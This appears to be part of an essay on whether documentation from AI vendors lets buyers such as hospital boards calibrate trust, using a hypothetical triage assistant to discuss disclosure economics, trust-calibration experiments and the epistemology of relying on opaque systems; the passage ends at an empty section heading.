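Suppose triage assistants come in five equally common grades of quality, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and hospitals pay more for an assistant they believe to be better. Each vendor knows its own grade and can either prove it or keep quiet, but can't lie. If every vendor kept quiet, hospitals would expect the average, grade 3, so vendors with a 4 or 5 would earn more by proving their grade. Once they do, hospitals work out that the silent vendors have grades 1 to 3, and lower their estimate for them to 2. Vendors with a 3 now gain by proving their grade, which lowers the estimate to 1.5, and then vendors with a 2 do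 the same. Only vendors with a 1 are left, and hospitals treat silence as proof of that grade. Economists call this *unraveling*.

The argument depends on several premises:

- The vendor knows the quality of its product.
- The hospital knows that the vendor knows.
- The vendor can prove its claims, and false claims are impossible or too costly.
- Disclosure costs the vendor nothing.
- Every hospital ranks the products in the same order.
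- The hospital notices silence and reasons correctly about why the vendor chose it.

If all of these held, the board could assume the worst possible result whenever a vendor said nothing about toddlers, and few vendors would stay silent.

Sellers in real markets often keep quiet. The failure of unraveling is one of the three main theoretical questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey of the field.

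Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory game designed to meet most of its premises. One participant, the sender, learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second participant, the receiver, or show nothing. The sender couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers when it was accurate.

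Senders showed high numbers and tended to hide low ones. Receivers should have responded to silence with very low guesses, but many guessed too high. Senders who hid their numbers generally expected receivers to guess too high, and on average they were right. Receivers kept making this mistake unless they were repeatedly told how their guesses had turned out.

This is stronger evidence about silence than most of the experiments on omission neglect, because the receivers could hardly miss a blank where a number should have been. They also knew that somebody had chosen to leave it blank, and why that person might want to, but they still didn't draw a strong enough conclusion. People in Enke's experiment also neglected hidden numbers, although they knew the rule for hiding them. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of a similar neglect among people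 who made investment decisions after learning how others had fared. A column on VoxEU, an economic policy site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a seller's silence means.

A hospital seems unlikely to get the feedback that the receivers needed. It buys a triage assistant once every several years, and if the assistant underestimates the seriousness of a toddler's fever, the staff may never trace the error to a subject missing from the card.

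### Which premises fail for AI documents

So the premise that hospitals notice silence and interpret it correctly is doubtful, and most of the other premises fail too. The most damaging failure is probably that vendors often don't know how good their own products are. The triage vendor can't disclose how its assistant performs on toddlers if it never tested it on them.

Vendors that don't know their own grade also make it easier for informed vendors to hide a low one. Suppose 100 vendors are spread evenly over the five grades and 50 of them don't know their grade. Those 50 stay silent and have an average grade of 3. Of the other 50, ten have each grade. If the twenty with a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the average grade of the 70 silent vendors is (50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2)/70, or about 2.6. A vendor with a 3 still gains by proving its grade, but a vendor with a 2 does better by staying silent,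 so the unraveling stops even though the hospitals reason perfectly.

The example also shows that hospitals shouldn't always assume the worst. If they treated every silent vendor as a 1, they would reject many decent products whose makers hadn't tested them. The right estimate depends on how many vendors haven't tested their products, which the hospitals don't know either.

A vendor also can't easily prove that its assistant is right 92% of the time when the hospital can't see the test records, and competitors can publish equally impressive figures from easier tests. Honest vendors then gain less from disclosure, because hospitals can't tell which figures came from harder tests.

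Disclosure also costs money, mainly for testing. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) treats this as a separate problem, because when testing and reporting cost money, sellers may test and report too little or too much. A hospital also can't treat silence about training data or filters as evidence of poor quality, since the makers of good products have the same legal and security reasons to keep quiet.

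Buyers also differ in how they rank AI products. A children's hospital cares most about how well a product works for toddlers, while a clinic in a retirement town may care more about speed. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) showed that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, firms with good products, as well as those with bad ones, may choose to stay silent even if disclosure is free. Language models are an extreme case because buyers use them for thousands of different jobs.

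The premise about lying comes closest to being true. A vendor that invents test results risks losing its contracts and possibly being prosecuted, so false claims are probably much rarer than omissions. But this only helps the board assess the claims in the card, not what the card leaves out.

The disclosure scores of the large AI companies also fit a market where unraveling has stalled. If buyers had assumed the worst about every unanswered question, companies should have answered nearly all the questions they could. In the 2025 transparency index, IBM nearly did, but xAI and Midjourney disclosed very little and evidently didn't expect silence to hurt them more than disclosure would.

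## Does more or clearer documentation make trust better calibrated?

If buyers penalized vendors for withholding information, as economists once expected, vendors would disclose far more than they do, but longer documents wouldn't necessarily make hospitals' trust more accurate. In the experiments so far, extra information has changed trust only modestly. In one, it improved people's decisions without making them rely on AI more often.

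### Trust, calibration and decisions

Documentation could raise trust, calibrate trust or improve decisions, and studies often fail to separate these effects. Suppose the triage assistant is right about 92% of adults and 60% of toddlers, and a nurse who has read nothing about it expects it to be right about 75% of each group. If a brochure raises her trust so that she expects 90% for both, she is nearly correct about adults, but her expectation for toddlers is now 30 points too high instead of 15.

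A document that gave both figures would calibrate her trust, but her decisions might not improve, because on a busy night she may have no time to check the assistant's answer about a toddler. Her decisions could also improve while her overall trust stayed the same, if she checked answers about toddlers more often and answers about adults less often.

An average can also hide poor calibration. If half of her patients were toddlers, the assistant would be right 76% of the time. Her original guess of 75% would then look very accurate, but it wouldn't help her decide which answers to check.

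### Early experiments on explanations

René Kizilcec's 2016 paper *How Much Information?* describes an online course in which students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, but a short explanation of the procedure prevented this. When the explanation also included the raw grades and how the algorithm had adjusted them, the benefit disappeared. Kizilcec measured only trust, so the result doesn't show how much trust the system deserved.

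In a 2019 study, *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave some users of a nutrition adviser a real explanation of its advice and others an explanation with no content. Both groups reported similar levels of trust. This is weak evidence because only thirty people took part, but it is a problem for any study in which an explanation raises trust, since people may be responding to being given a reason, whatever it says.

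Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied what people did as well as what they felt. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see the model's formula, which weighted each feature, such as floor area, while for others the model was a black box. The formula used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

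People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it better. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than people who couldn't.

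This is probably because the formula took up their attention. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out which apartments were unusual, and the difference between the groups almost vanished. The attention explanation also fits Enke's finding that people neglected hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average. The formula accurately and completely described how the model worked, but people still had to notice for themselves when it didn't suit a particular apartment.

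### Telling people about a weakness

A developer could instead tell users directly where a system is likely to fail. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses in advance and expected disclosing limitations to calibrate trust best.

Each participant judged 15 predictions by a system that classifies images of skin lesions. For each one, they saw the image, scores for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma and how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The best estimators earned a bonus, which encouraged care without rewarding exaggerated trust.

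Before the task, five groups received different introductions. The table gives each group's average trust during the task, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model before adjusting for differences between participants.

| What the introduction included | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| No example predictions | 0.67 |
| Two confident predictions | 0.70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 0.71 |
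| One of each | 0.71 |
| One of each, plus a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction | 0.73 |

The people who had read about a weakness trusted the system most. The gap between them and the least informed group was about 0.06, or 0.057 after adjusting for factors such as a general tendency to trust AI. It was the only statistically reliable difference from either group. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the gap was no longer reliable after the adjustment.

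This result doesn't show that the warning itself raised trust, though it may reassure a vendor who fears that admitting a limitation will scare customers away. The group that saw one example of each kind, without the warning, trusted the system almost as much, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The examples may account for most of the increase. The study also had no group given an equally long but uninformative introduction, so Eiband's worry applies here too.

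It is harder to tell whether the warning improved calibration. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks, such as the system's accuracy on the cases each person had seen. The warned group's distance differed from the least informed group's on three of the six benchmarks for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The researchers count this as partial support for the hypothesis, but they don't state whether the warned group was closer to the benchmarks or further away. The result therefore shows that the introduction affected calibration on some measures, but not that it helped.

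The researchers also conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introductions. Each participant received one of five sets of cases, and on average the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust was calibrated, while the introductions explained another 3%. Part of this gap probably arises because the system was more accurate on some sets than on others. A participant who rated every case 0.7 would therefore be closer to the benchmark with one set than with another, even if they had noticed nothing about the system's accuracy. In the trust ratings, where this problem doesn't arise, the sets explained 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added 5.4%.

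Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve with experience, but they found no evidence that it did over the 15 cases. They couldn't get a reliable statistical model of calibration over time, so they may have missed an improvement. Participants also never found out the correct diagnoses, which left them little to learn from.

### Better decisions with no more reliance

Participants in *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) found out after every decision whether it had been correct, but they still learned only a little about how many of the available systems were bad. The experiment had 330 participants and 30 rounds. In each round, a participant judged a skin lesion, a loan application or a possibly fake hotel review, and could decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

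Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score for each system, which described it only narrowly. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems scored high because the score didn't reflect problems with the systems' data. How useful a high score was therefore depended on how many systems were bad. The middle two columns below are calculated from the experiment's settings, and the last gives the measured benefit of showing the scores, with each correct answer worth 30 coins.

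| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | How often a system with a high score is right | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 67% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 34% | 8.0 (could be chance) |

People working alone get about 50 to 60% of these tasks right, according to earlier research that Erlei and colleagues cite. Relying on a system with a high score is therefore sensible in the first two markets and a mistake in the third.

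Showing people the scores changed which systems they chose, but not how often they used AI. When three of the ten systems were bad, this gave people about one more correct answer in every ten, a benefit that measuring only reliance would have missed. But when nine were bad, people who saw the scores still handed over decisions they would have done better to make themselves.

A final group of 30 people, also in the market with nine bad systems, saw both the accuracy scores and the quality of the data, so they could identify the good system with certainty. This helped them choose a system, and they earned much more than people without that information. But they still relied on the system too little, delegating only 57.7% of their decisions to it even though it was right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence,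 a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

The hospital's board has a harder task than these participants, who could compare ten products on the same scale, with every score true. The board may be looking at one product whose vendor chose the test. But its members have medical training, and Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists rationally combined AI advice with their own judgment. They also cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions when the AI's signal was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain.

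### Labels that replace reading

The accuracy scores in that experiment resemble the simple labels proposed for AI models, like the energy labels on washing machines. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed labels of this kind to 16 practitioners, most of whom had experience building AI systems, and then showed them longer documents, including a research paper, a model card and a fact sheet.

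The practitioners liked how quick the labels were to use. One remarked that once you know the label, "you don't even have to read" the sources. Labels are meant to save that reading, but relying on them is risky because people misread some of the entries. "Robustness" on the label referred to how well the model performed on deliberately altered inputs, but one person took it to mean that the model rarely hallucinates (makes things up). Others couldn't tell how the overall grade combined the separate measurements.

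The labels also seemed to influence what people considered important. They mentioned energy use much more often after seeing it on a label. A similar label for triage assistants, with grades for speed, accuracy and energy use, might make the board pay more attention to electricity but not to children.

These interviews recorded opinions, so they can't show whether labels calibrate trust. Fischer and colleagues cite one earlier study in which labels increased people's trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an increase.

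### When a document feels clear

A board member who stops reading because a label is so easy to understand is an example of what worries the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. The argument of Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't investigate everything thoroughly, so they need some signal that they have thought about a matter enough.
2. The feeling that the matter is clear is one of the signals they use.
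3. Something can produce this feeling in people who don't understand the matter.
4. It can therefore lead them to stop investigating before they find what is wrong.

People have limited time and attention, but it is less certain that they take a feeling of clarity as a cue to stop inquiring. Nguyen calls this claim a supposition that needs more empirical work. The evidence offered for it is indirect. For example, people are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a legible font.

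Nguyen argues that people can feel they understand a subject when they don't. Understanding lets people sort new cases, see how they connect and explain them to others, and a set of categories can make all of this feel easy even if the categories fit the world badly. Nguyen describes a university that automatically counted students' test scores as evidence that a course met its learning outcomes. Those outcomes in turn supported the department's outcomes and finally the university's "Core Values". A teacher could see how everything connected and justify any course in the approved terms, even if the students had learned nothing worthwhile and nobody had intended to deceive anyone.

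Suppose the triage vendor sends the hospital a well-organised 200-page report. It opens with a table of twelve risks, each with a test, a score, a threshold, a colour and a page reference. "Patient population" is green because overall accuracy was above 90%, but that figure came only from adults. A board member can find any entry in seconds and explain the whole scheme to the hospital's director. If someone asks about population risks, she has an answer ready, and it doesn't occur to her that children weren't tested.

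Nguyen's argument fits the table well but the other 199 pages less well, because people may stop reading those out of boredom or exhaustion rather than a sense of clarity. The apartment experiments are better evidence for this kind of overload than for seductive clarity. The courtroom experiments by Brenner and colleagues come closest to supporting Nguyen. In them, people who had heard one coherent side of a case were at least as confident as people who had heard both, but the experiments didn't measure whether people stopped looking for more information. A more direct test would give several boards the same facts in tidy or untidy reports and count how many further questions each board asked.

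Judging a statement by its clarity is sometimes reasonable. Nguyen cites Reber and Unkelbach, who argue that ease of understanding is a good guide to truth where most of the statements people encounter are true. Most statements in a vendor's report probably are true, but readers can't learn anything about what the report leaves out from how easy it is to read.

Nguyen advises becoming suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, as many people have learned to be suspicious of food that is a little too delicious. In a related paper, *The dark side of clarity*, Nie (2024) argues that the feeling that something is clear can sometimes be epistemically damaging. But readers who were suspicious of clear documents would penalise vendors who write well, and a muddled report could hide the missing children just as easily. It seems more useful to treat clarity as no evidence either way about completeness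 than as evidence of a trick.

### Information that readers can't check or use

Even a board member who read all 200 pages attentively might be no better placed to judge the assistant. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that greater openness can add to a flood of information that people can't sort or check. To place their trust well, people need to be able to assess what others tell them. The board, for example, can't assess the vendor's 92% figure without the test records and someone who knows how to use them.

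In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. Two of these are that a large disclosure can bury important facts among unimportant ones, and that disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act. For example, a nurse who read that the assistant performs badly with toddlers would have better calibrated trust in it, but the toddlers would be no safer if she had no authority to switch it off for them.

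### Reading on behalf of others

The best reply to these objections is that each hospital doesn't have to read and judge the documents by itself, because other people can do it on the hospital's behalf. A statistician may notice that a test covered only adults, and a journalist can turn that into a headline that every hospital manager understands. Fischer's practitioners already work partly this way, since many said they relied most on general media and journalistic articles.

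Public documents have allowed outsiders to find mistakes. Epic's documentation included a score for its sepsis model, so researchers in Michigan could compare their own results with it. The news site TNW could correct its misleading comparison of OpenAI's models because ARC Prize had reported which harness produced which score. In both cases, a few specialists who read closely helped many people who never opened the original documents.

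Disclosure can also change what sellers do. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that restaurants improved their hygiene when inspectors' grades became prominent, and that customers moved towards restaurants with better grades. In health care, public report cards on providers affected patients' choices but also encouraged providers to choose which patients they treated. A vendor could similarly test its assistant only on easy cases.

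This reply makes a long technical report easier to defend. If specialists read it, 200 pages may be an advantage, as long as somebody also writes a short version for the board. But specialists and journalists mostly examine well-known products. Hundreds of experts may read the report on the model inside the triage assistant. The vendor's report is the only one that covers the assistant's use in an emergency department, and it may have no expert readers outside the hospitals that buy it.

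## Can a deployer be justified in relying on a system known only through documents?

If no outside expert has read the vendor's report, the hospital's board has only the vendor's word for how well the assistant works. Scientists take each other's word all the time, despite the Royal Society of London's motto, *Nullius in verba*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* entry translates roughly as "take no one's word for it". A hospital could hardly function without doing the same.

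### Other people's reasons

Most of what anyone believes rests on evidence that somebody else holds. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) says he believes that relativity physics is correct, although he can't follow the mathematics in the books that support it. He argues that such a belief can be rational, because if one person has good reasons to believe that another has good reasons to believe a claim, then the first person has good reasons to believe it too.

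B's reasons are unusual because they concern A. They show that A has done the work needed to find out whether *p* is true, but they add nothing to the case for *p*. B may learn about A from a third person, who learned from a fourth, but somebody at the end of the chain must have the evidence for *p*.

*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* objects that B's reason for believing A is evidence for *p*. This seems right in the everyday sense of "evidence", since a good doctor's diagnosis makes it more likely that the patient has the disease. Hardwig anticipated the dispute and replied that B's reasons depend on A's, whatever we call them. The dependence is what matters for the hospital. If the vendor never tested the assistant on toddlers, evidence of the vendor's competence and honesty cannot show the board how the assistant performs on them.

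Hardwig argues that someone who refused to depend on experts would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody has the time or talent to investigate everything. He therefore thinks a lay person should usually defer to experts, but he allows exceptions when the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to lay people than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves.

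A vendor has an interest in selling its product, so on Hardwig's account the board could reasonably decline to defer to it. If the board asked an independent statistician instead, it would still depend on an expert, but one with no product to sell.

### Whose word is it?

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for what people learn from being told things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* discusses what reason a hearer has to take a speaker's word, given that speakers can lie, make mistakes or word things misleadingly. A vendor's report seems to be testimony, since the vendor presents it as true and expects hospitals to act on it, though it may be hard to say who the speaker is.

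Hardwig describes a 99-author physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the group knows something that none of its members knows.

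A company's report is like the physics paper in that engineers, testers and lawyers may each have contributed a part. But the physicists signed their names and met to argue about the draft, while a hospital may not know who wrote the vendor's report or whether the testers saw the final version.

It can still make sense to trust the company as a whole. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* argues that institutions could respond to the trust people place in them, while narrow AI systems can't. A vendor, unlike the assistant, can treat a hospital's reliance on its figures as a reason to check them. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, complain that philosophers have largely neglected how medical AI mediates trust within institutions. The nurse, for example, probably trusts the assistant because her hospital approved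 it. If the board relied on the vendor's word, so does she, perhaps without realising it.

Hardwig's account of how knowledge passes through a group also shows where the board's reasoning could fail. Each participant contributes something:

- The model developer knows how the language model behaved in its own tests.
- The vendor knows that the assistant agreed with a senior nurse in 92% of 4,000 adult visits.
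- The hospital's software team knows which settings the hospital uses.
- The board concludes that the assistant will be reliable in its emergency department.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless somebody also knows that the hospital's settings and patients are similar enough to those in the vendor's test. There may well be nobody who knows this, because the vendor hasn't seen the hospital's patients, the software team hasn't seen the test, and the board may assume that one of them has made the comparison. The board's belief can then lack support even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

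### An argument that reliance on AI is blind

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that AI causes a deeper problem, which better comparisons wouldn't solve. The argument is about scientists, but much of it seems to apply to hospitals:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they can trust those colleagues to act responsibly, and if the scientific community keeps that trust in check through training, peer review and good records.
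3. AI applications can't take responsibility for anything, so scientists can rely on them but can't trust them in this sense.
4. Ordinary instruments can't take responsibility either, but somebody understands how they work and can answer for them. A scientist who uses one is really trusting that person.
5. Many AI applications are essentially opaque, so nobody fully understands how they work, including their developers.
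6. Nobody can therefore take full, informed responsibility for these applications, and scientists who rely on them do so blindly.

Trust here has a moral element. A colleague who fakes data betrays the people who trusted her, but when a microscope breaks, its users are only disappointed. On this view, people crossing a bridge trust its engineers and builders and only rely on the bridge itself.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers' accepted account of trust in science can't explain why it is acceptable for scientists to use AI, but not that they should stop using it. Koskinen also sets aside opacity that results from trade secrets, so the argument applies to the rule that the triage assistant's model learned, but not to facts the vendor knows, such as the system prompt.

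Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects mainly to the last two steps. He says that "taking responsibility" for a system could mean understanding everything relevant about how it works internally, or it could mean being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Koskinen's argument depends on the first, stronger meaning, which Peters considers untenable.

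One of his examples is a three-year-old. Parents don't fully understand why their son does what he does, yet they are commonly liable for the damage he causes. This shows that people can be responsible for something they don't understand, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to rely on it, because knowing who is liable for damage is no reason to think that it won't happen again.

Peters's other example is more convincing. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds, so if responsibility required complete understanding, they couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions. He thinks science has peer review, reporting guidelines and replication partly because human minds are opaque, and that developers and outside auditors could set up similar controls for AI.

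Koskinen had already considered a version of this comparison. In science, the justification for a claim doesn't have to match the thoughts that led someone to it, but it must be public so others can examine it. A researcher might get an idea in a dream and then support it with an experiment. With an opaque AI application, there may be no independent justification, only an approximate reconstruction of what the software did. Peters replies that researchers' explanations are often reconstructions too, and that their colleagues accept them if they are plausible and fit the existing data.

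Both seem partly right about the hospital. If a doctor classifies a man with jaw pain as urgent, a colleague can check her reasons against his heart tracing, whatever went through her mind. The colleague could check the assistant's short explanation in the same way. But nurses use the assistant to decide quickly, often before anyone has done the tests that would confirm or refute its answer, so in practice they have to rely on how often it has been right before.

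Peters's weaker condition isn't easy to meet either. The model developer, the vendor and the hospital each control part of the assistant, so there may be nobody who can monitor and control the whole. Contracts could fix this problem, though not the opacity of the model. Peters also points out that simple, transparent models often perform as well as complex ones on well-structured data. Age, pulse and blood pressure are such data, so the board might ask the vendor whether a readable scoring rule could do part of the job.

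### A record in place of an explanation

People relied on aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, because it had worked before. In 2018, Durán and Formanek defended relying on computer simulations for a similar reason, and called their view *computational reliabilism*. As Koskinen explains, they start from process reliabilism, a theory associated with Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. On their view, scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results.

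Durán and Formanek list four kinds of support for the claim that a program is reliable. Engineers can verify that the program computes what its designers intended and validate its results against the real world. They can analyse its robustness by testing whether the results hold up when the inputs or assumptions change. People can also look at how earlier uses of the program turned out, and draw on expert knowledge. Each source must itself be reliable. A vendor's test, for instance, adds little if the vendor marked the answers carelessly.

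Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists actually do, but objects that it ignores the difference between relying on something and trusting someone. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, answers that relying on an opaque system requires that the system be reliable, not that anyone trust it. The people to trust are those who tested it, and the justification for relying on the system depends on whether they have established, by convincing empirical means, that it is reliable in a given context.

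Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It is a favourable case because researchers had already determined many shapes by experiment and could compare the predictions with them. The triage assistant's output can be compared only with a senior nurse's judgment, which is a weaker standard.

Even AlphaFold's record is limited. Zakharova (2024) points out in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers have not tested most of its predictions but take them at face value in further work such as drug discovery, where experiments come much later. Relying on the untested predictions may be reasonable if those proteins resemble the tested ones, but we can't learn whether they do from the success of the tested predictions.

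Baron and Fan disagree about whether people can appropriately trust AI that nobody can explain. Baron argues that they can, given a "sound inductive basis", while Fan argues that the AI's opacity rules this out. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. If Baron is right, the hospital needs evidence from cases similar enough to its own to support a prediction, but it doesn't need an explanation of the model.

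### Which conditions does the record cover?

Under reliabilism, therefore, the board needs to know the conditions under which the assistant has worked, rather than how it works. A narrow description helps least with this because it omits what the test did not cover.

Suppose a quarter of the hospital's patients are children, and the specialised medical model is unavailable a tenth of the time, regardless of who the patient is. The invented rates below show how often the assistant would agree with a senior nurse in each situation.

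| Patient and model | Agreement with the nurse | Share of the vendor's test | Share of the hospital's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, specialised model | 92% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Adult, general model | 80% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Child, specialised model | 60% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Child, general model | 45% | 0% | 2.5% |

The overall rate at the hospital is the average of the four rates, weighted by the share of visits:

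0.675 × 92% + 0.075 × 80% + 0.225 × 60% + 0.025 × 45% ≈ 83%.

The vendor's 92% figure is correct, but it describes only the first row. The other three rows make up about a third of the hospital's visits, and the vendor's record doesn't cover them.

The table also illustrates the *generality problem*, a well-known difficulty for reliabilism. Any single judgment can be described as the result of many processes, some broader than others, and these can differ in reliability. Suppose a nurse enters the details of a feverish two-year-old while the medical model is down. The process that produces the answer is right 83% of the time if it is described as "the assistant", about 59% if it is "the assistant with children" and 45% if it is "the general model with children". (These figures treat the nurse as always right.) The narrowest description is the most useful here, but the nurse can use it only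 if she knows that the general model is answering.

People often use a sign of quality for a purpose it doesn't suit. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) writes that scientists have a history of taking markers of credibility out of context and reusing them inappropriately, which Lee calls "inference by false ascent". Lee is writing about AI tools that evaluate research, but a board makes much the same mistake when it treats a score from a test on adults as valid for its whole emergency department.

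A good record at other hospitals would help justify relying on a system, because it covers more kinds of patients than the vendor's own test. But many hospitals had bought Epic's sepsis model before the Michigan researchers published their disappointing results. A long list of customers is little evidence that a product works well unless some of them have measured its performance.

### Trust as not asking

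Once users are familiar with a system, they seldom think about its record of reliability. Nguyen, who warned about the seductive feeling of clarity, also proposes that one form of trust is an *unquestioning attitude*. A climber who trusts a rope in this sense doesn't keep wondering whether it will hold. People can trust objects in this way because the attitude doesn't require the objects to have motives or feel responsible.

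*Caveat Usor* applies this idea to AI. To trust an AI system as a source of information about a domain is to stop questioning its answers about that domain. A nurse could trust the triage assistant about adults but still question its answers about children. This kind of trust is useful in a busy emergency department, where a nurse who doubted every answer would gain little from using the assistant.

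The paper nevertheless argues that nobody should trust an AI system blindly. Users should also be vigilant, which means being ready to suspend their trust when they see signs that something is wrong. A vigilant user is like a driver who listens to the radio but still notices a strange noise from the engine. Vigilance does not involve actively searching for faults, which would be incompatible with trust.

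A vigilant user can react to a fault only after it produces a sign. Koskinen makes a similar point about scientists who use image classifiers. They will probably notice if the software labels a seagull as a toaster, but they could miss a subtler mistake. A nurse would likewise notice if the assistant classified an unconscious man as "not urgent", but she probably wouldn't notice if it placed feverish toddlers one level too low. An unannounced switch to the general model wouldn't change how the screen looks.

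An unquestioning attitude can therefore be sensible for the nurse while she works, but only if somebody else asked the questions earlier. Koskinen argues that a responsible scientist shouldn't adopt this attitude towards an instrument without good reasons. For a nurse, her hospital's approval of the assistant is arguably a good reason, provided the board didn't simply take the vendor's report on trust.

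### Two hospitals with the same report

Suppose two hospitals, Eastside and Westside, buy the triage assistant. Both admit only adults, and their patients closely resemble those in the vendor's test. Both boards have read the same report, which correctly states that the assistant agrees with a senior nurse in 92% of the cases that the specialised medical model answers.

At Eastside, the specialised model answers every request. At Westside, a technician mistyped a setting during installation, so every request has gone to the general model, which agrees with the nurse only 80% of the time. Neither hospital has checked which model is running. Both boards believe their assistant agrees with the nurse about 92% of the time, but only Eastside's board is right.

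On Hardwig's account, the two boards are in the same position. Each has good reasons to believe what the vendor reported about its test. But nobody at either hospital has evidence about which model is running there, so neither board's chain of reasons supports its belief about that model. Eastside's belief happens to be true, but Eastside has no better grounds for it than Westside has for its own.

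A simple reliabilist might disagree, because Eastside's system is right more often. On that view, a nurse at Eastside could be justified in accepting an answer while a nurse at Westside wasn't, even if both read the same words. Durán and Formanek's version of reliabilism also requires users to be able to show that the system is reliable, which neither hospital can do yet. Ortmann's condition gives the same result, because nobody has established that either installation falls within the context of the vendor's test.

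Koskinen's objection applies equally to both, since nobody fully understands either model. But essential opacity doesn't cause Westside's problem. The vendor could check a log to see which model is running, so at both hospitals somebody could take informed responsibility for that.

The case also shows the difference between being justified and knowing. Many philosophers hold that a belief true only by luck isn't knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Eastside's board seems to be in a similar position, because a slip of a technician's finger would have made its belief false without changing the report.

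Individual doctors may face the same difficulty. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that using AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, although the systems are often very accurate. Even if this argument is right, a doctor can reasonably act without knowing. Doctors routinely order treatment when they think a diagnosis is likely but aren't certain. But they need a fair idea of how likely it is, and Westside's doctors have the wrong idea.

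One could defend both boards by arguing that installations usually match the vendor's report. Suppose 90 in 100 do and the rest run the general model. Each board could then expect the assistant to agree with a senior nurse in about 91% of cases, which is hardly worse than the report's figure. If the boards had no way to check the installation, it might well be reasonable to go ahead.

But checking is easy, and the possible harm is large. A hospital with 50,000 visits a year would see 6,000 more disagreements a year with the general model than with the specialised one. With a one-in-ten chance of a mismatch, skipping the check adds an expected 600 disagreements a year, some of which will involve patients who needed urgent care. Asking the vendor for a week's log might take an hour. Neither board was justified in relying on the assistant without checking, even though Eastside was lucky.

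The board could always ask for one more check, but no hospital could confirm every detail of a system with this many parts, and Hardwig's argument against doing everything oneself applies here too. A board can reasonably skip checking for a fault when it has good evidence that the fault is rare, when the fault would do little harm, or when looking for it would use more resources than it could save. But it can't simply assume that the configuration is right. Gao and colleagues tested commercial services rather than hospital installations, but their results suggest that mismatches are too common to ignore.

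The check could itself be a document. If the vendor sent each hospital a signed record of which model had answered during its first week, Eastside's board would have good reason to apply the 92% to its own assistant, and Westside's would discover the mistake. Both boards would still know the assistant only through documents, but each would have one describing the system its own nurses were using.

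## What has happened when other industries certified machines from documents?

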